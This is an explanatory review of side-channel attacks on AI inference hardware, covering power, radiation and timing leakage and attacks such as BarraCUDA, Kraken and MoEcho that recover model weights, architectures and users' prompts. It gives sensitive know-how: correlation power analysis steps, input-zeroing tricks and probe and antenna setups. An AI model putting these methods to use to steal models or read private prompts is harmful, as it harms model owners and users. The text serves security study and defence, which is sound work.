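# Side-channel leakage from AI inference hardware and hardware-level isolation of what observers can see

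## How a chip that runs a model leaks information

A computer chip calculates by moving electric charge. As it does so, it draws current, gives off heat and weak radio waves, and takes a certain time to finish. If any of these effects depends on the data being processed, someone who measures it can infer something about that data. Security engineers call this unintended leak a side channel. In a covert channel, a sender deliberately varies the chip's activity to pass data to a receiver who measures the same kinds of effects.

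Side channels first became a concern in cryptography, where the secret is a short key. A chip that runs an AI model holds larger secrets, including the model itself and the text users type into it. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware*, a survey by Mohammadi, Hashemi and Mohammadi (2025), cites an estimate that training a model on the scale of GPT-4 costs over $100 million, an expense that someone who copies the model avoids. The users' text may be a medical history or a draft contract.

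### What the hardware does during inference

Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output. A neural network consists of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, multiplies them by its weights (the numbers that training fixed), adds up the products and puts each sum through a simple non-linear function, the activation function. For a single artificial neuron with inputs *x*, weights *w* and a constant *b*:

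output = activation(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *b*)

Each layer's outputs are the next layer's inputs, and nearly all the arithmetic consists of multiplying weights by inputs. An observer who knows one factor and can measure something about the product has a way to infer the other.

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first processes the whole prompt at once and produces one token, a phase called prefill. In the next phase, called decode, it makes one pass through all its layers for each further token and adds that token to the context for the next pass. At the end of a pass, the model has a hidden state, a list of numbers that summarizes the context so far. A final large multiplication turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small model from Meta, the hidden state has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary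 has 128,256 tokens.

An outsider can see this rhythm. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) held a small magnetic probe against the underside of a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer, while it ran that model. Their recording of a five-token reply has one long block for prefill and four shorter, repeating blocks for decode. A closer view of one token shows the sixteen layers one after another and then the final multiplication. A recording of power, radiation or timing while the hardware works is called a trace.

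Many recent models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only a few of the model's many sub-networks, called experts. *MoEcho* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied DeepSeek-V2 Lite, where each mixture-of-experts layer has 64 experts and a small routing network picks six of them for each token. Because the choice depends on the text, the input affects which computations the chip performs as well as the numbers in them.

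### Why power depends on the data

Chips consist of transistors that switch on and off, and each switch charges or discharges a tiny capacitance in the wires and gates around it. Part of the power a chip draws is static, a constant drain. The rest is dynamic, and engineers approximate it as

*P* ≈ *α* · *C* · *V*² · *f*

where *C* is the capacitance, *V* the supply voltage, *f* the clock frequency and *α* the activity, meaning the fraction of the circuit that switches in a clock cycle. For a given chip *C* hardly changes. The activity does, because a wire that carries the same bit twice in a row has nothing to charge. Kocher, Jaffe and colleagues (2011), in *Introduction to differential power analysis*, give a small example: more transistors may switch when a processor adds the hexadecimal bytes A7 and B9 than when it adds 01 and 00.

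To exploit this, an observer needs a leakage model, which is a formula that predicts the measured signal from the data being processed. The simplest one in common use is the Hamming weight, the number of ones in a binary value. It suits small microcontrollers that reset their data lines to zero before each transfer, because each 1 then causes a transition. Where a new value overwrites an old one directly, the Hamming distance (the number of bits that differ between the two) is usually the better predictor. *On the limitations of analysing worst-case dynamic energy of processing* (2016) reports that the power of an addition instruction rises by about 4.4 milliwatts for each 1 in the result and 1.3 milliwatts for each 1 in the operands. Those two terms left at most 12 milliwatts of the data-dependent variation unexplained.

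Data-centre chips show the same effect on a larger scale. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues, 2022) reports the power an NVIDIA A100, a graphics processor (GPU) of the kind that runs large models, drew while multiplying matrices of one fixed size. The chip drew about 398 watts when the entries were random and about 239 watts when every entry of a matrix was equal. Power depended less on the values themselves than on how much they changed from one row or column to the next. The readings came from the GPU's own sensor at ten samples a second, so detecting an effect this large requires no laboratory equipment. The comparison is extreme, since no trained model has weights that are all the same, and the gap between two real prompts is presumably far smaller.

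### Why it radiates

A changing current produces a changing magnetic field, and the loops of wire in a chip and its circuit board act as small, unintended antennas. How much an observer can learn from their emissions depends on distance. In the near field, the region close to the source, the field of a small loop weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, and a probe can single out one part of a chip. This usually requires physical access to the device. In the far field, the energy travels as a radio wave whose strength falls only in inverse proportion to distance, but the observer also picks up emissions from other devices in the room.

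The near field of a small source extends about one sixth of a wavelength, which is half a metre at 100 megahertz and five centimetres at one gigahertz. Alhalawani and colleagues blanked out parts of their recordings and found that the information lay below 150 megahertz. They measured in the near field, so their result doesn't show that an antenna across the room would work as well.

### Why it takes longer on some data

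*Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* (Kocher, 1996) lists the usual reasons why running time varies with the input. Programs branch and skip unnecessary steps. Some instructions take longer on some numbers. Data also takes longer to fetch when it isn't already in the cache, a small, fast memory beside the processor.

The cache is a particular problem on shared machines, because different people's programs compete for space in it. If one program's data has pushed out another's, the second program's next access to the displaced data is slow, and its owner learns something about what the first program accessed. Power-saving features have a similar effect. A processor can cut power to an idle unit, and the next instruction that needs the unit must wait for it to power back up, so the delay depends on whether anyone used the unit recently.

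Data can also affect a chip's clock frequency by changing how much power the chip draws. *DGEMM performance is data-dependent* (2019) reports that matrix multiplications on ordinary processors ran at a higher clock frequency and finished sooner as more bits of the matrix entries were made identical. A similar effect was larger on a newer chip, an NVIDIA B300 GPU. According to *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a batch of multiplications on one B300 took 31.1 milliseconds with normally distributed random weights and 18.9 milliseconds, or 39% less, when only the weights were changed to zero.

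This probably happens because busier data pushes the chip to its power limit, and the chip slows its clock to stay under it. But the result comes from a single run without power or clock readings, so the cause is unconfirmed. The same work also cites experiments on an A100 in which changing the data changed power draw by almost 40% but left the running time unchanged to the microsecond, at a matrix size chosen to avoid throttling. Data may affect running time this way only when a chip is near its power limit.

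*Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks* (Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes digital side channels, such as timing and memory-access patterns, from physical ones, such as power use and radiation. Designers can nearly eliminate digital leaks by making the hardware always take the same steps in the same amount of time, but its transistors still switch according to the data, so it still leaks information through power use and radiation.

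### From cryptographic keys to neural networks

Kocher's 1996 work started modern side-channel research. He attacked programs that raise a number to a secret power, recovering the power one bit at a time. For each bit, he guessed the value, predicted which inputs should make the next step slow, and checked the prediction against the total times. With 250 timings per trial, the correct guess fit the data better than the wrong one in about 88% of trials. He treated the attack as a signal detection problem, and later work has done the same.

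Three years later, Kocher, Jaffe and Jun did the same with power consumption in *Differential Power Analysis*. They split power traces into two groups according to a guessed bit and compared the groups' averages. A wrong guess makes the split effectively random, so the averages converge, while a right guess leaves a difference at the moments when the chip handles that bit. They reported extracting keys from almost 50 products. They also mentioned that an AM radio can pick up strong signals from many cryptographic devices, and that the US government had long run a classified programme, TEMPEST, against leaks through electromagnetic radiation.

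The signal-to-noise ratio compares the variation that the secret causes with all the other variation in the measurement. Kocher and colleagues later published figures from 4,000 traces of one smart card. The power reading at the critical moment averaged 116.9 units when a certain bit was 1 and 121.9 when it was 0, with a standard deviation of about 10 in both cases. The ratio of variances is roughly 0.06, so a single trace is nearly useless. But with about 2,000 traces for each bit value, the difference between the averages is uncertain by only about 0.3 units, which makes a gap of 5 unmistakable.

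Noise alone is a weak defence because an attacker can average it out over many measurements. The number of measurements needed grows roughly with the square of the noise. In an example of Kocher's, 1,000 timings are enough to attack a system whose times vary by 10 milliseconds, and random delays a hundred times larger raise that number to ten million. Collecting that many is a real obstacle, but cryptographers are used to much wider margins. Dubey and colleagues give a reason to expect models to be more exposed than keys. A cryptographic system can replace its key periodically, which limits how many traces an attacker can collect on it, but a deployed model keeps the same weights and so has no such limit.

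*CSI Neural Network* (Batina, Bhasin and colleagues, 2018; published at USENIX Security in 2019) extended these methods to neural networks in general. It attacked the ordinary operations that all networks share, while earlier attacks on special-purpose accelerators had relied on particular design choices in those chips. The researchers used a near-field probe to measure radiation from two microcontrollers, an 8-bit ATmega328P with its package opened and a 32-bit ARM Cortex-M3.

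The researchers could read much of the network's design almost directly from the traces. Multiplications and activation functions look different in a trace, so they could count neurons by eye. They could identify the activation functions by their timing: the simplest took about 6 microseconds on average and the slowest about 814. They recovered the weights with correlation power analysis, which tests guesses of a secret by correlating the signal expected under each guess with the measured signal. About 1,000 traces were enough to find a weight on the smaller chip to roughly two decimal places. The ARM chip, which had a noisier signal, required twice as many.

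The attack doesn't need to recover weights exactly. In one test it returned 0.890625 for a weight of 0.89, which makes no practical difference to a network, whereas a single wrong bit makes a recovered cryptographic key useless. An attacker who already knows the weights can use the same method to recover a secret input from a single trace, because the first layer multiplies each input number by many weights in turn, so one trace contains many measurements of each number.

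The networks were tiny, however. The largest in the paper's figures had three hidden layers of six, five and five neurons, and the chips performed one operation at a time. The effort of the attack grows in proportion to the number of weights, so it would be harder against a model with a billion parameters running on a chip that does thousands of multiplications at once.

### What can leak

Weights are the most valuable secret and, on large chips, probably the hardest to get. A model's architecture (the number, type and size of its layers) is much easier to get because it shapes the whole trace. *Energon* (2025) describes power readings from a laptop GPU that rise in steps as it runs a transformer, the standard design for language models. The readings are about 6 watts while the part that reads the input is active and 20 watts while the part that writes the output is active, and the pattern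 follows the number of blocks in the model. Cache measurements can be even more precise. Mohammadi and colleagues recount an attack named Cache Telepathy that reduced the possible architectures of VGG-16, an older image-recognition network, from 5.4 trillion to 16.

Prompts and outputs leak because the hidden state depends on them. Alhalawani and colleagues trained a classifier on traces from a reference device to identify which of 50 health- and privacy-related words the model was producing, and it was 97.2% accurate. A second method estimated the hidden state itself and looked up the nearest token in the full vocabulary. It was correct 94.3% of the time for words in its training traces. For other words, the correct token was among the first hundred candidates in 67% of cases, which helps more with narrowing down the topic than with identifying the word. They could also reconstruct the gist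 of a prompt from the same estimated state.

Those figures come from favourable conditions. The processor ran at a fixed clock speed, the target word was always the second token of the reply, a trigger signal marked the relevant part of each trace during collection, and the best results took about 2,000 training traces per word. An attacker recording a stranger's conversation in the field would not have these advantages, though they could take their time training on their own device.

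Expert choices can reveal what is in a prompt and its response. During prefill, an observer may learn how many of the prompt's tokens each expert handled, and during decode, which experts handled each new token. Ding and colleagues first recorded these choices directly for prompts about different illnesses. Of the model's 1,664 experts, 353 had significantly different loads for the common cold and haemophilia, and 85 did for two kinds of cancer. They then inferred the choices from cache and GPU measurements, and reported 99.8% success at identifying patients' private inputs in healthcare records and 92.8% at reconstructing responses.

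An attacker may also want to learn training-set membership, meaning whether a particular record, such as one person's medical file, was in the data used to train the model. *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) studies the use of power measurements to infer this, whereas earlier power attacks mostly aimed to copy the model or recover its inputs.

### Where the observer stands

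These results depend on the observer's position. A secret that is easy to read with a probe on the chip may be inaccessible to another user of the same server, and vice versa.

| Observer | What they need | What they can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Software on the same machine | An account, a rented virtual machine or malware | Cache and timing differences; sometimes performance counters and the chip's own power readings |
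| The host operator | Control of the operating system or of the layer that runs virtual machines | All of that, plus memory requests and scheduling |
| A probe on the board | The device in hand | Near-field radiation from one part of the chip, or its supply current |
| An antenna in the next room | A place nearby | Radiation that carries through the wall, mixed with everyone else's |
| An inspector's sensor on the supply cable | The owner's consent | Total power of a chip, server or rack over time |

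Software can measure some physical signals, so the line between software and physical attacks is less firm than the table suggests. Intel processors report their energy use through the RAPL interface, and *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes attacks that use it to learn a neural network's architecture without physical access to the machine. Leakage also depends on how the model is deployed. Some cache attacks on local language models watch the processor fetch entries from the model's token table, but *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) points out that this leak is absent when the whole model fits in the GPU's memory.

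The host operator is hard to guard against because customers who rent computing power run their models on the operator's machine. The usual protection is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a processor mode that encrypts a program's memory and isolates it from the operator. The hardware proves to the customer that this mode is on through attestation, a signed statement of what the hardware is and what software it runs. The signature depends on a root of trust, a small hardware component with its own keys that all the other security checks also rely on. The customer checks the statement before sending any secrets.

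Encrypting memory hides its contents but does not, by itself, hide when a program accesses it. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey, describes attacks in which an untrusted operating system tracks a protected program by watching its page faults, which occur when the program needs a block of memory and the operating system has to intervene. Another attack, Foreshadow, recovered keys from Intel's SGX, a trusted execution environment (TEE), through a flaw in how the processor executes instructions ahead of time. Signatures made with those keys then provide little assurance, because an attacker could forge them.

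Unlike the other observers, the inspector has permission. An outside body might want to confirm what a data centre's chips are doing, and power is a natural thing to measure. But a sensor good enough for the agreed check may also pick up information the owner never agreed to reveal. Proposals for observation isolation would therefore confine such measurements to protected hardware that releases only an agreed result.

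To assess each demonstration and defence, we need to know which observer learns what, what the attack requires, and which hardware boundary would stop it. The requirements include traces, hours and equipment, as well as anything the attacker had to know beforehand, such as the architecture or the inputs. The boundary has to fit the observer. For example, memory encryption doesn't protect against a probe on the board, nor does a metal shield around the rack protect against malware inside it.

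## Reading weights with a probe above the chip: BarraCUDA and Kraken

Batina and colleagues recovered weights from microcontrollers that performed one multiplication at a time. A GPU performs hundreds or thousands at once and runs at a much higher clock speed, and for several years physical attacks on GPUs recovered only a network's architecture. Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues (2023), in *BarraCUDA*, were the first to recover weights too, from the GPU's general-purpose cores. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, recovered weights from Tensor Cores, the specialised units that now do most of the matrix multiplication in AI. Both teams held a probe close to the chip and applied correlation power analysis (CPA) to its radiation instead of its power consumption.

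### How CPA tests a guess

CPA requires the chip to combine a number the attacker knows with one they don't, such as an input with a weight. The attacker runs the network on many known inputs and records a trace for each. For every value the weight could have, they calculate what the chip would have produced from each input and use a leakage model to turn each result into a predicted signal. The prediction is either the result's Hamming weight (its count of 1 bits) or its Hamming distance from the value it replaces.

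The attacker then compares each guess's list of predictions, *h*, with the list of measurements, *t*, using the correlation coefficient:

*ρ* = cov(*h*, *t*) / (*σ*ₕ · *σ*ₜ)

The covariance in the numerator is positive when *h* and *t* tend to rise and fall together. Dividing it by the product of the two standard deviations puts the result on a scale from −1 to 1. The attacker picks the guess with the strongest correlation.

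Suppose a chip multiplies the inputs 1, 3, 5 and 7 by a secret weight, and the attacker wants to know whether the weight is 3 or 5.

| Input | Product if the weight is 3 | 1 bits | Product if the weight is 5 | 1 bits | Measured signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 (binary 11) | 2 | 5 (binary 101) | 2 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 9 (binary 1001) | 2 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 1.9 |
| 5 | 15 (binary 1111) | 4 | 25 (binary 11001) | 3 | 4.2 |
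| 7 | 21 (binary 10101) | 3 | 35 (binary 100011) | 3 | 3.0 |

The measurements correlate at about 0.996 with the predictions for 3 and about −0.08 with those for 5, so 3 is the better guess. The attacker doesn't need to know how many millivolts each 1 bit adds, because correlation doesn't depend on the signal's scale.

Real attacks have far more noise and far more candidates, 256 for an 8-bit weight and tens of thousands for a 16-bit one. With so many candidates, some wrong ones will correlate well by chance until the attacker has enough traces. *Guess My Weight* (2026), which deals with floating-point weights, therefore treats a candidate as more likely to be right if its correlation is consistently high.

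In the toy case, it is also impossible to tell a weight of 3 from a weight of 6, however many traces are collected. A weight of 6 gives the products 6, 18, 30 and 42, whose Hamming weights are 2, 2, 4 and 3, the same as for a weight of 3, because doubling a binary number only shifts its digits. The two can be told apart once the chip adds something to the product. If it adds 1 each time, the Hamming weights are 1, 2, 1 and 3 for a weight of 3, and 3, 3, 5 and 4 for a weight of 6.

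Neural networks do such additions constantly, because each neuron adds up its products one after another. Each new partial sum is the old one plus the next product:

*s*ⱼ = *s*ⱼ₋₁ + *w*ⱼ*x*ⱼ

An attacker who knows the previous sum and the next input can guess the next weight, calculate the new sum, and repeat this for each weight after it. Brosch, Probst and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, also found the first multiplication a poor target. On their test chip, they had to guess the first two weights together, which raised the number of candidates from 256 to 65,536. They could then guess the remaining weights one at a time, but every step relies on the earlier guesses being right.

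### BarraCUDA: weights from general-purpose cores

BarraCUDA, published at USENIX Security in 2025, describes an attack on two of Nvidia's Jetson boards, small computers with a built-in GPU that manufacturers put in drones, cameras and robots. The attack depends on unlimited physical access to the board, which an attacker can get by buying such a device. To place the probe, the researchers removed the heat sink and cooled the board with a fan. They assumed that the attacker already knew the network's architecture and had a second, identical board to practise on. They ran networks with weights they had chosen on the practice board to learn when each weight shows up in a trace. Because Nvidia doesn't publish the code, they also had to reverse-engineer the compiled program to find the order in which it adds the products of weights and inputs.

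The team attacked EfficientNet-B0, an image-recognition network. On the older board, the Jetson Nano, the network used 16-bit floating-point weights, and the team searched the roughly 35,000 possible values between −5 and 5. Some weights required up to 20 million traces. Recording the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another day or two because the GPU's clock is unsteady and its threads don't run on a fixed schedule. Each weight then took about six minutes of computing. The team reports recovering 9,564 parameters from the first two layers.

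The newer Jetson Orin Nano ran the network with 8-bit integer weights, which were easier to recover. Each weight took about 300,000 traces on average and 3 million at most, and a day of recording was enough. Running 16 images at once instead of one raised the requirement only to about 500,000 traces. But the team recovered just 316 parameters, all from the first layer. The processor multiplies four pairs of numbers in one instruction and adds all four products to the running sum before it stores anything. In this network's first layer, only one of the four pairs held data, so the stored result depended on a single weight. From the second layer on, all four pairs held data, so an attacker would have to guess four weights together, with about 4.3 billion possible combinations.

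An attacker can get around this by choosing inputs that are zero in three of the four positions. This worked on a separate one-layer network, where the attacker controls the layer's inputs directly. For deeper layers, the attacker would need to find images that produce zeros in the right positions, and the team left open whether this works in practice.

Since one set of recordings serves for many weights, computing takes more effort than recording. At six minutes each, five million weights would take 57 years on one machine, though the work is easy to divide among many. The researchers concluded that extracting a full model was beyond their own means but within those of a well-funded company or state. They assumed, without testing it, that deeper layers would need no more traces than shallow ones, and their networks had random weights, not trained ones. Nvidia acknowledged the findings and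 advised customers to prevent physical access. The paper also suggests masking and shuffling, which disguise the link between the data and the signal inside the processor.

### Kraken: adding up the threads that share a weight

A GPU runs its threads in groups of 32, called warps, that carry out the same instruction together. This parallelism makes the effect of any single multiplication hard to detect, but an attacker can use its regularity. Kraken attacks a program in which one Tensor Core instruction multiplies 16 different sets of inputs by the same weights. The instruction then writes 16 results that all depend on the same weight to the registers of one warp at about the same time.

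BarraCUDA's leakage model predicted one register at a time and treated everything else as noise. Kraken's warp-level model predicts the total for all 16:

*P* = HD(*s*₁, *s*₁′) + HD(*s*₂, *s*₂′) + … + HD(*s*₁₆, *s*₁₆′)

Here HD is the Hamming distance, and *s* and *s*′ are the contents of a register before and after the instruction. If the 16 terms vary independently, their sum has 16 times the variance of a single term, so activity that was previously noise becomes part of the signal.

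The second improvement uses repetition over time. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across the whole image, so each weight is used many times within a single trace. The team added the predictions for two or three of these moments and correlated the total with the square of the summed measurements, a formula that worked best in their experiments. In one example that combined three moments, the correct value for the eighth weight of the first kernel ranked first after about 10,000 traces.

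The team used these methods to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a two-layer network on a Jetson Orin Nano. They again set three of every four inputs to zero, so each result depended on one 8-bit weight and they had only 256 candidates to test for each.

Kraken's average trace requirement is unclear, because the paper gives 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. Both figures seem to describe the warp-level model on its own. The paper contrasts them with the "millions" that BarraCUDA required, but BarraCUDA needed that many mainly for 16-bit weights on the older board. Its reported average for 8-bit weights on an Orin Nano was also 300,000. If Kraken's true average is 100,000, it needed a third as many traces. If it is 300,000, Kraken improved on BarraCUDA by matching its efficiency on a harder target, since it attacked different units at a higher clock speed. The 10,000-trace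 example is more impressive than either average, but it covers a single weight.

### An antenna a metre away

The attacks described so far require a probe almost touching the hardware. Kraken also tests an antenna on an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running the small language model Llama 3.2 1B. It treats the card's 2,565-megahertz clock as an accidental radio transmitter whose signal strength varies with the data, as in AM radio. A receiver tuned to that frequency can pick out the variation without recording the full signal.

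They placed the antenna 100 centimetres from the chip, behind glass, and ran 4,000 different inputs 500 times each, for 2 million traces in all. Averaging the 500 repeats of an input cuts random noise by a factor of about 22. They then targeted three weights in the model's first layer, one in each of the matrices that produce queries, keys and values (the vectors a transformer uses to decide which earlier tokens matter to the current one). The Tensor Core adds products in groups of eight, and each target was the eighth weight in its group. They assumed that the attacker already knew the other seven, which left 5,106 candidates for each target.

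The paper reports a key rank for each weight, which is the position of the true value when all candidates are sorted by correlation, starting from 0. The ranks were 0 for the query weight, 4 for the key weight and 11 for the value weight. Guessing would give an average rank of about 2,550, so the radiation almost certainly carried information about the weights. But only one of the three top candidates was correct, and an attacker would have no way to tell which one. More measurements might recover the other two weights. At 25 centimetres with no glass in the way, half as many traces gave better results.

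The team also ran a statistical test that checks only whether the signal changes when one weight changes, and it detected a difference with 300,000 traces. In at least some of these runs, however, the GPU was processing many copies of the same input in parallel, which presumably makes the copies' signals add up. An attacker wouldn't have this advantage against a server that processes different users' prompts together.

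It is debatable whether this was truly the far field. The paper puts the boundary at about one centimetre, using a formula based on the size of the source and treating the 2.5-centimetre chip as the source, but it notes that something else on the card might be radiating. If the source were 30 centimetres long, about the length of a large graphics card, the same formula would put the boundary at roughly 1.5 metres, beyond the antenna. For security, it matters more that nobody had to open the computer. Kraken describes this part of the work as a proof of concept that isn't yet practical. Antennas have recovered a model's architecture, a much coarser target than its weights, from farther away.

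### Unknown neighbours and fixed embeddings

The far-field attack is much harder without the seven known weights. The attacker must then guess their combined contribution, a 32-bit number, as well as the target weight, which adds a little over 12 bits. That makes up to 2⁴⁴ combinations (about 18 trillion) for each weight, compared with 5,106 in the experiment.

Even this requires the attacker to hold the other seven inputs constant while the eighth varies. That's feasible with an image network, where the attacker can set each pixel. A language model's prompt first passes through an embedding table, which replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers. The attacker can choose the token but not the individual numbers in its list, so they can't set seven of them to zero or hold them constant. The paper mentions two possible workarounds. One is to force bits to a constant value with a laser,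 which it calls possibly impractical. The other is to attack each multiplication inside the Tensor Core, but the team didn't know exactly how the unit adds up its products. So the method that recovered all 288 weights of a small image network doesn't carry over to language models.

### What happens in deeper layers

A complete theft would also require recovering the weights of every layer. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026) studied that problem in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* by simulating an attacker who knows the architecture and reads the exact Hamming weight or Hamming distance of every partial sum, without noise. Three of them had also worked on BarraCUDA, which makes their doubts somewhat more credible. The table shows how many traces this ideal attacker needed to build a copy as accurate as the original, with AES, a standard cipher, for comparison.

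| Target | Layers | Secret values | Noise-free traces needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AES cipher | 1 (first round) | 16 key bytes | Fewer than 10 |
| Small image network | 8 | About 550,000 weights | 5,000 |
| VGG-11 | 11 | About 9.7 million weights | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | About 11 million weights | 200,000 were not enough |

VGG-11 and ResNet-18 have about the same number of weights, so the difference between them comes mostly from depth. The pattern also appears within VGG-11, where 500 traces were enough for a good approximation of the second layer, but the third needed 1,000, the fourth 2,000 and the fifth 5,000. Qaiss and colleagues infer that the number of traces needed grows exponentially with depth. Three image networks are weak evidence for a general law, and nobody knows whether language models follow the same curve. But the result contradicts BarraCUDA's assumption that deeper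 layers would need no extra traces.

Part of the reason is rounding. In the 16-bit floating-point format, the gap between neighbouring numbers widens as the numbers get larger. After 8, the next number the format can hold is 8.0078125. If a running sum stands at 8 and the next product is 0.003, the chip rounds the result back to 8, so that trace contains no information about the weight. Sums tend to grow as a neuron adds more products, so the later weights in a long sum often have no effect on it. Ciphers avoid the problem because they use exact arithmetic and are designed so that a change in one bit spreads widely.

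Deeper layers also process less varied data, and CPA needs variety to tell candidates apart. An image classifier gradually discards detail until only a category is left, and many of its intermediate numbers are zero. When Qaiss and colleagues gave their eight-layer network random weights between −5 and 5, as in the BarraCUDA experiments, its outputs overflowed the number format from the fourth layer on, and the attack failed completely on those layers. The attack got much further with trained weights. Real photographs also worked better than the random inputs used in earlier attacks. Success on the first layers of a random network is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on the later layers of a trained one.

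To find a realistic noise level, Qaiss and colleagues reran BarraCUDA's experiment in simulation and raised the noise until the success rate matched what the BarraCUDA team had told them. At that level, with 12.24 million traces, the simulated attack recovered about 86% of the first layer's weights and 76% of the second's exactly. But this test used random weights and gave the attacker the true value of every earlier weight. With a trained network and an attacker who had to rely on their own earlier answers, the shares fell to 33.9% and 1.74%.

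These last figures, the best available estimate of what BarraCUDA's method would achieve against a real model, are poor. They could be too pessimistic about newer methods. The researchers inferred the noise level indirectly, and their simulated attack uses only one moment per weight, whereas Kraken adds up many. They also note that models with integer weights might be easier to attack, but didn't test this. Yet the attack failed on ResNet-18, a small model by today's standards, even with no noise at all, so a better probe wouldn't have helped. The computing for that attempt cost more than $5,000.

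### A rough copy may be good enough

Unlike a stolen key, a stolen model is useful even if some of its weights are slightly off. With 5,000 noise-free traces, Qaiss and colleagues built a copy of the eight-layer network that matched its 84.45% accuracy, although they didn't recover every weight exactly even with 150,000 traces. The rounding that makes some weights hard to recover also often removes the effect of small errors in them. When the researchers changed one weight by the smallest possible step, the running sum returned to its correct value within a few additions in more than 80% of cases.

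Some mistakes are larger but easy to repair. If a neuron's inputs are all positive or zero, CPA can confuse a weight with its negative. In the last layer, this can make the copy misclassify one whole category. The attacker can spot this with a few labelled images and flip the signs.

Stealing only part of a network is also useful, because an attacker can keep the early layers they read and train the rest themselves. For all three networks, the more layers the attacker had recovered, the less training data they needed to match the original. The finished copy was also more useful for designing inputs that fool the original. Partial theft seems a more plausible threat than full extraction, at least for a camera or a drone whose owner can measure it for weeks. But the attacker still has to read those early layers under real noise, and the simulated attack did badly at that.

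### Parallelism: a protection with exceptions

Brosch and colleagues measured how well parallel computation hides a single weight from an attacker who records a whole chip's power use. They considered a common design in which many units take the same input at once and each multiplies it by a different weight.

Because the units share an input, their power use is partly correlated, and a wrong guess can match the total better than any of the true weights. In a simulation without noise, the true weight stopped being the best match at about 15 parallel units. On a real programmable chip, run at 1 megahertz to make measurement easier, the attack succeeded with about 20,000 traces when there was a single unit, but failed with eight or more units even with 100,000 traces.

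Attackers usually compensate for a weak signal by collecting more traces, but this only averages out activity that is unrelated to the input. It can still work when the other units process different inputs. If they share the input, their activity doesn't average out, and the attacker needs a probe that picks up only a few units at a time, which on the real chip meant four or fewer.

Kraken exploited the opposite arrangement, in which many threads apply the same weight to different inputs, so their signals reinforce the right guess. The instruction it attacked also applied weights from eight kernels to the same inputs, which should have made the attack harder, but it still succeeded with a probe near the active part of the chip. The limits of eight and 15 therefore describe whole-chip power measurements on one kind of design, and a GPU maker can't rely on them against someone with a near-field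 probe.

Such an attacker would face other problems in a data centre, where conditions are very different from those in the published attacks. The two Jetson boards have one and eight streaming multiprocessors, the blocks of cores from which Nvidia builds its GPUs, while its data-centre chips have more than a hundred. BarraCUDA suggests scanning each block and, for a large model that keeps all of them busy, using several probes at once. That means working under the cooling system of a machine in service, and Kraken warns that even a consumer card may overheat and shut down without its heat sink. Large models also run across several chips, and the attacker has to know the inputs, which on a busy server come from other people.

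### Would a fine-tuned adapter be easier to steal?

The Kraken team have a reply to the objection that a language model has too many weights. Many companies don't train a model from scratch. They take a public one and adjust it with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves each large matrix *W* alone and trains two narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, whose product is added to it:

*W*′ = *W* + *BA*

An attacker who has identified the public model only has to recover *A* and *B*, which have far fewer weights than the full matrices. In Llama 3.2 1B, the query matrix in each layer has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, or about 4.2 million weights. If *A* and *B* have a rank of 8, meaning that *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, they have 32,768 weights in total. Across the model's 16 layers, that is about 524,000 weights, compared with 67 million in the full query matrices.

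This is a good argument about the amount of work, but half a million weights would still take six years on one machine at BarraCUDA's rate of six minutes per weight. That rate was for 35,000 candidates per weight, a tiny fraction of the 18 trillion combinations the attacker may face here. The adapter also sits behind the same embedding table, so the attacker has no more control over its inputs than before. And because every layer has an adapter, the attacker has to get the early ones right to work out the inputs to the later ones.

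The team also did not extract an adapter. The three weights in the antenna test belonged to the model's ordinary matrices, and the test was possible only because the neighbouring weights were known. In an adapter, every weight is secret. Developers can also add *BA* into *W* before they deploy the model, so that the chip never handles *A* or *B* separately. The attacker would then have to read entries of the combined matrix and subtract the public values, and some of the differences might be small enough to be lost to rounding.

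An attacker may be able to get the same thing more easily without measuring any hardware. *StolenLoRA* (2025) copies the adapters of large image models by sending the model synthetic images and training a substitute on its answers. It wasn't tested on language models. But CPA requires an attacker who can watch the model process thousands of known inputs, and such an attacker can often see the outputs too.

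## Reading a model's architecture from metres away: ModelSpy

A model's architecture shows up in a much coarser signal than its weights do. To recover a weight, an attacker has to detect the effect of one number among thousands that the chip handles at once. But each layer does one kind of work, often for several milliseconds, and layers differ in how long they run, how much power they draw and how often they fetch data from memory. In most networks, these differences depend on the size of the input but hardly at all on its content, so one recording can be enough. The attacker can also run thousands of networks on their own GPU and train a classifier on the recordings.

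*Peering Inside the Black-Box* (Xiao, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents ModelSpy, an attack that uses an antenna several metres from the target to estimate the sequence of layers in an unknown network and each layer's settings, such as its size. The paper was one of ten winners of the Best Paper Award at NDSS, a security conference (NDSS, 2026). ModelSpy builds on two attacks published in 2022, one that used a sensor on a cable and one that used an antenna.

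### From the power cable to an antenna

In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) held a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. The cable's current follows the chip's total activity. A GPU finishes one step of a network, such as a convolution or an activation function, before it starts the next, and the current drops sharply in the pause between them. The drops mark where each step begins and ends, and the shape of the signal between drops depends on the type of step.

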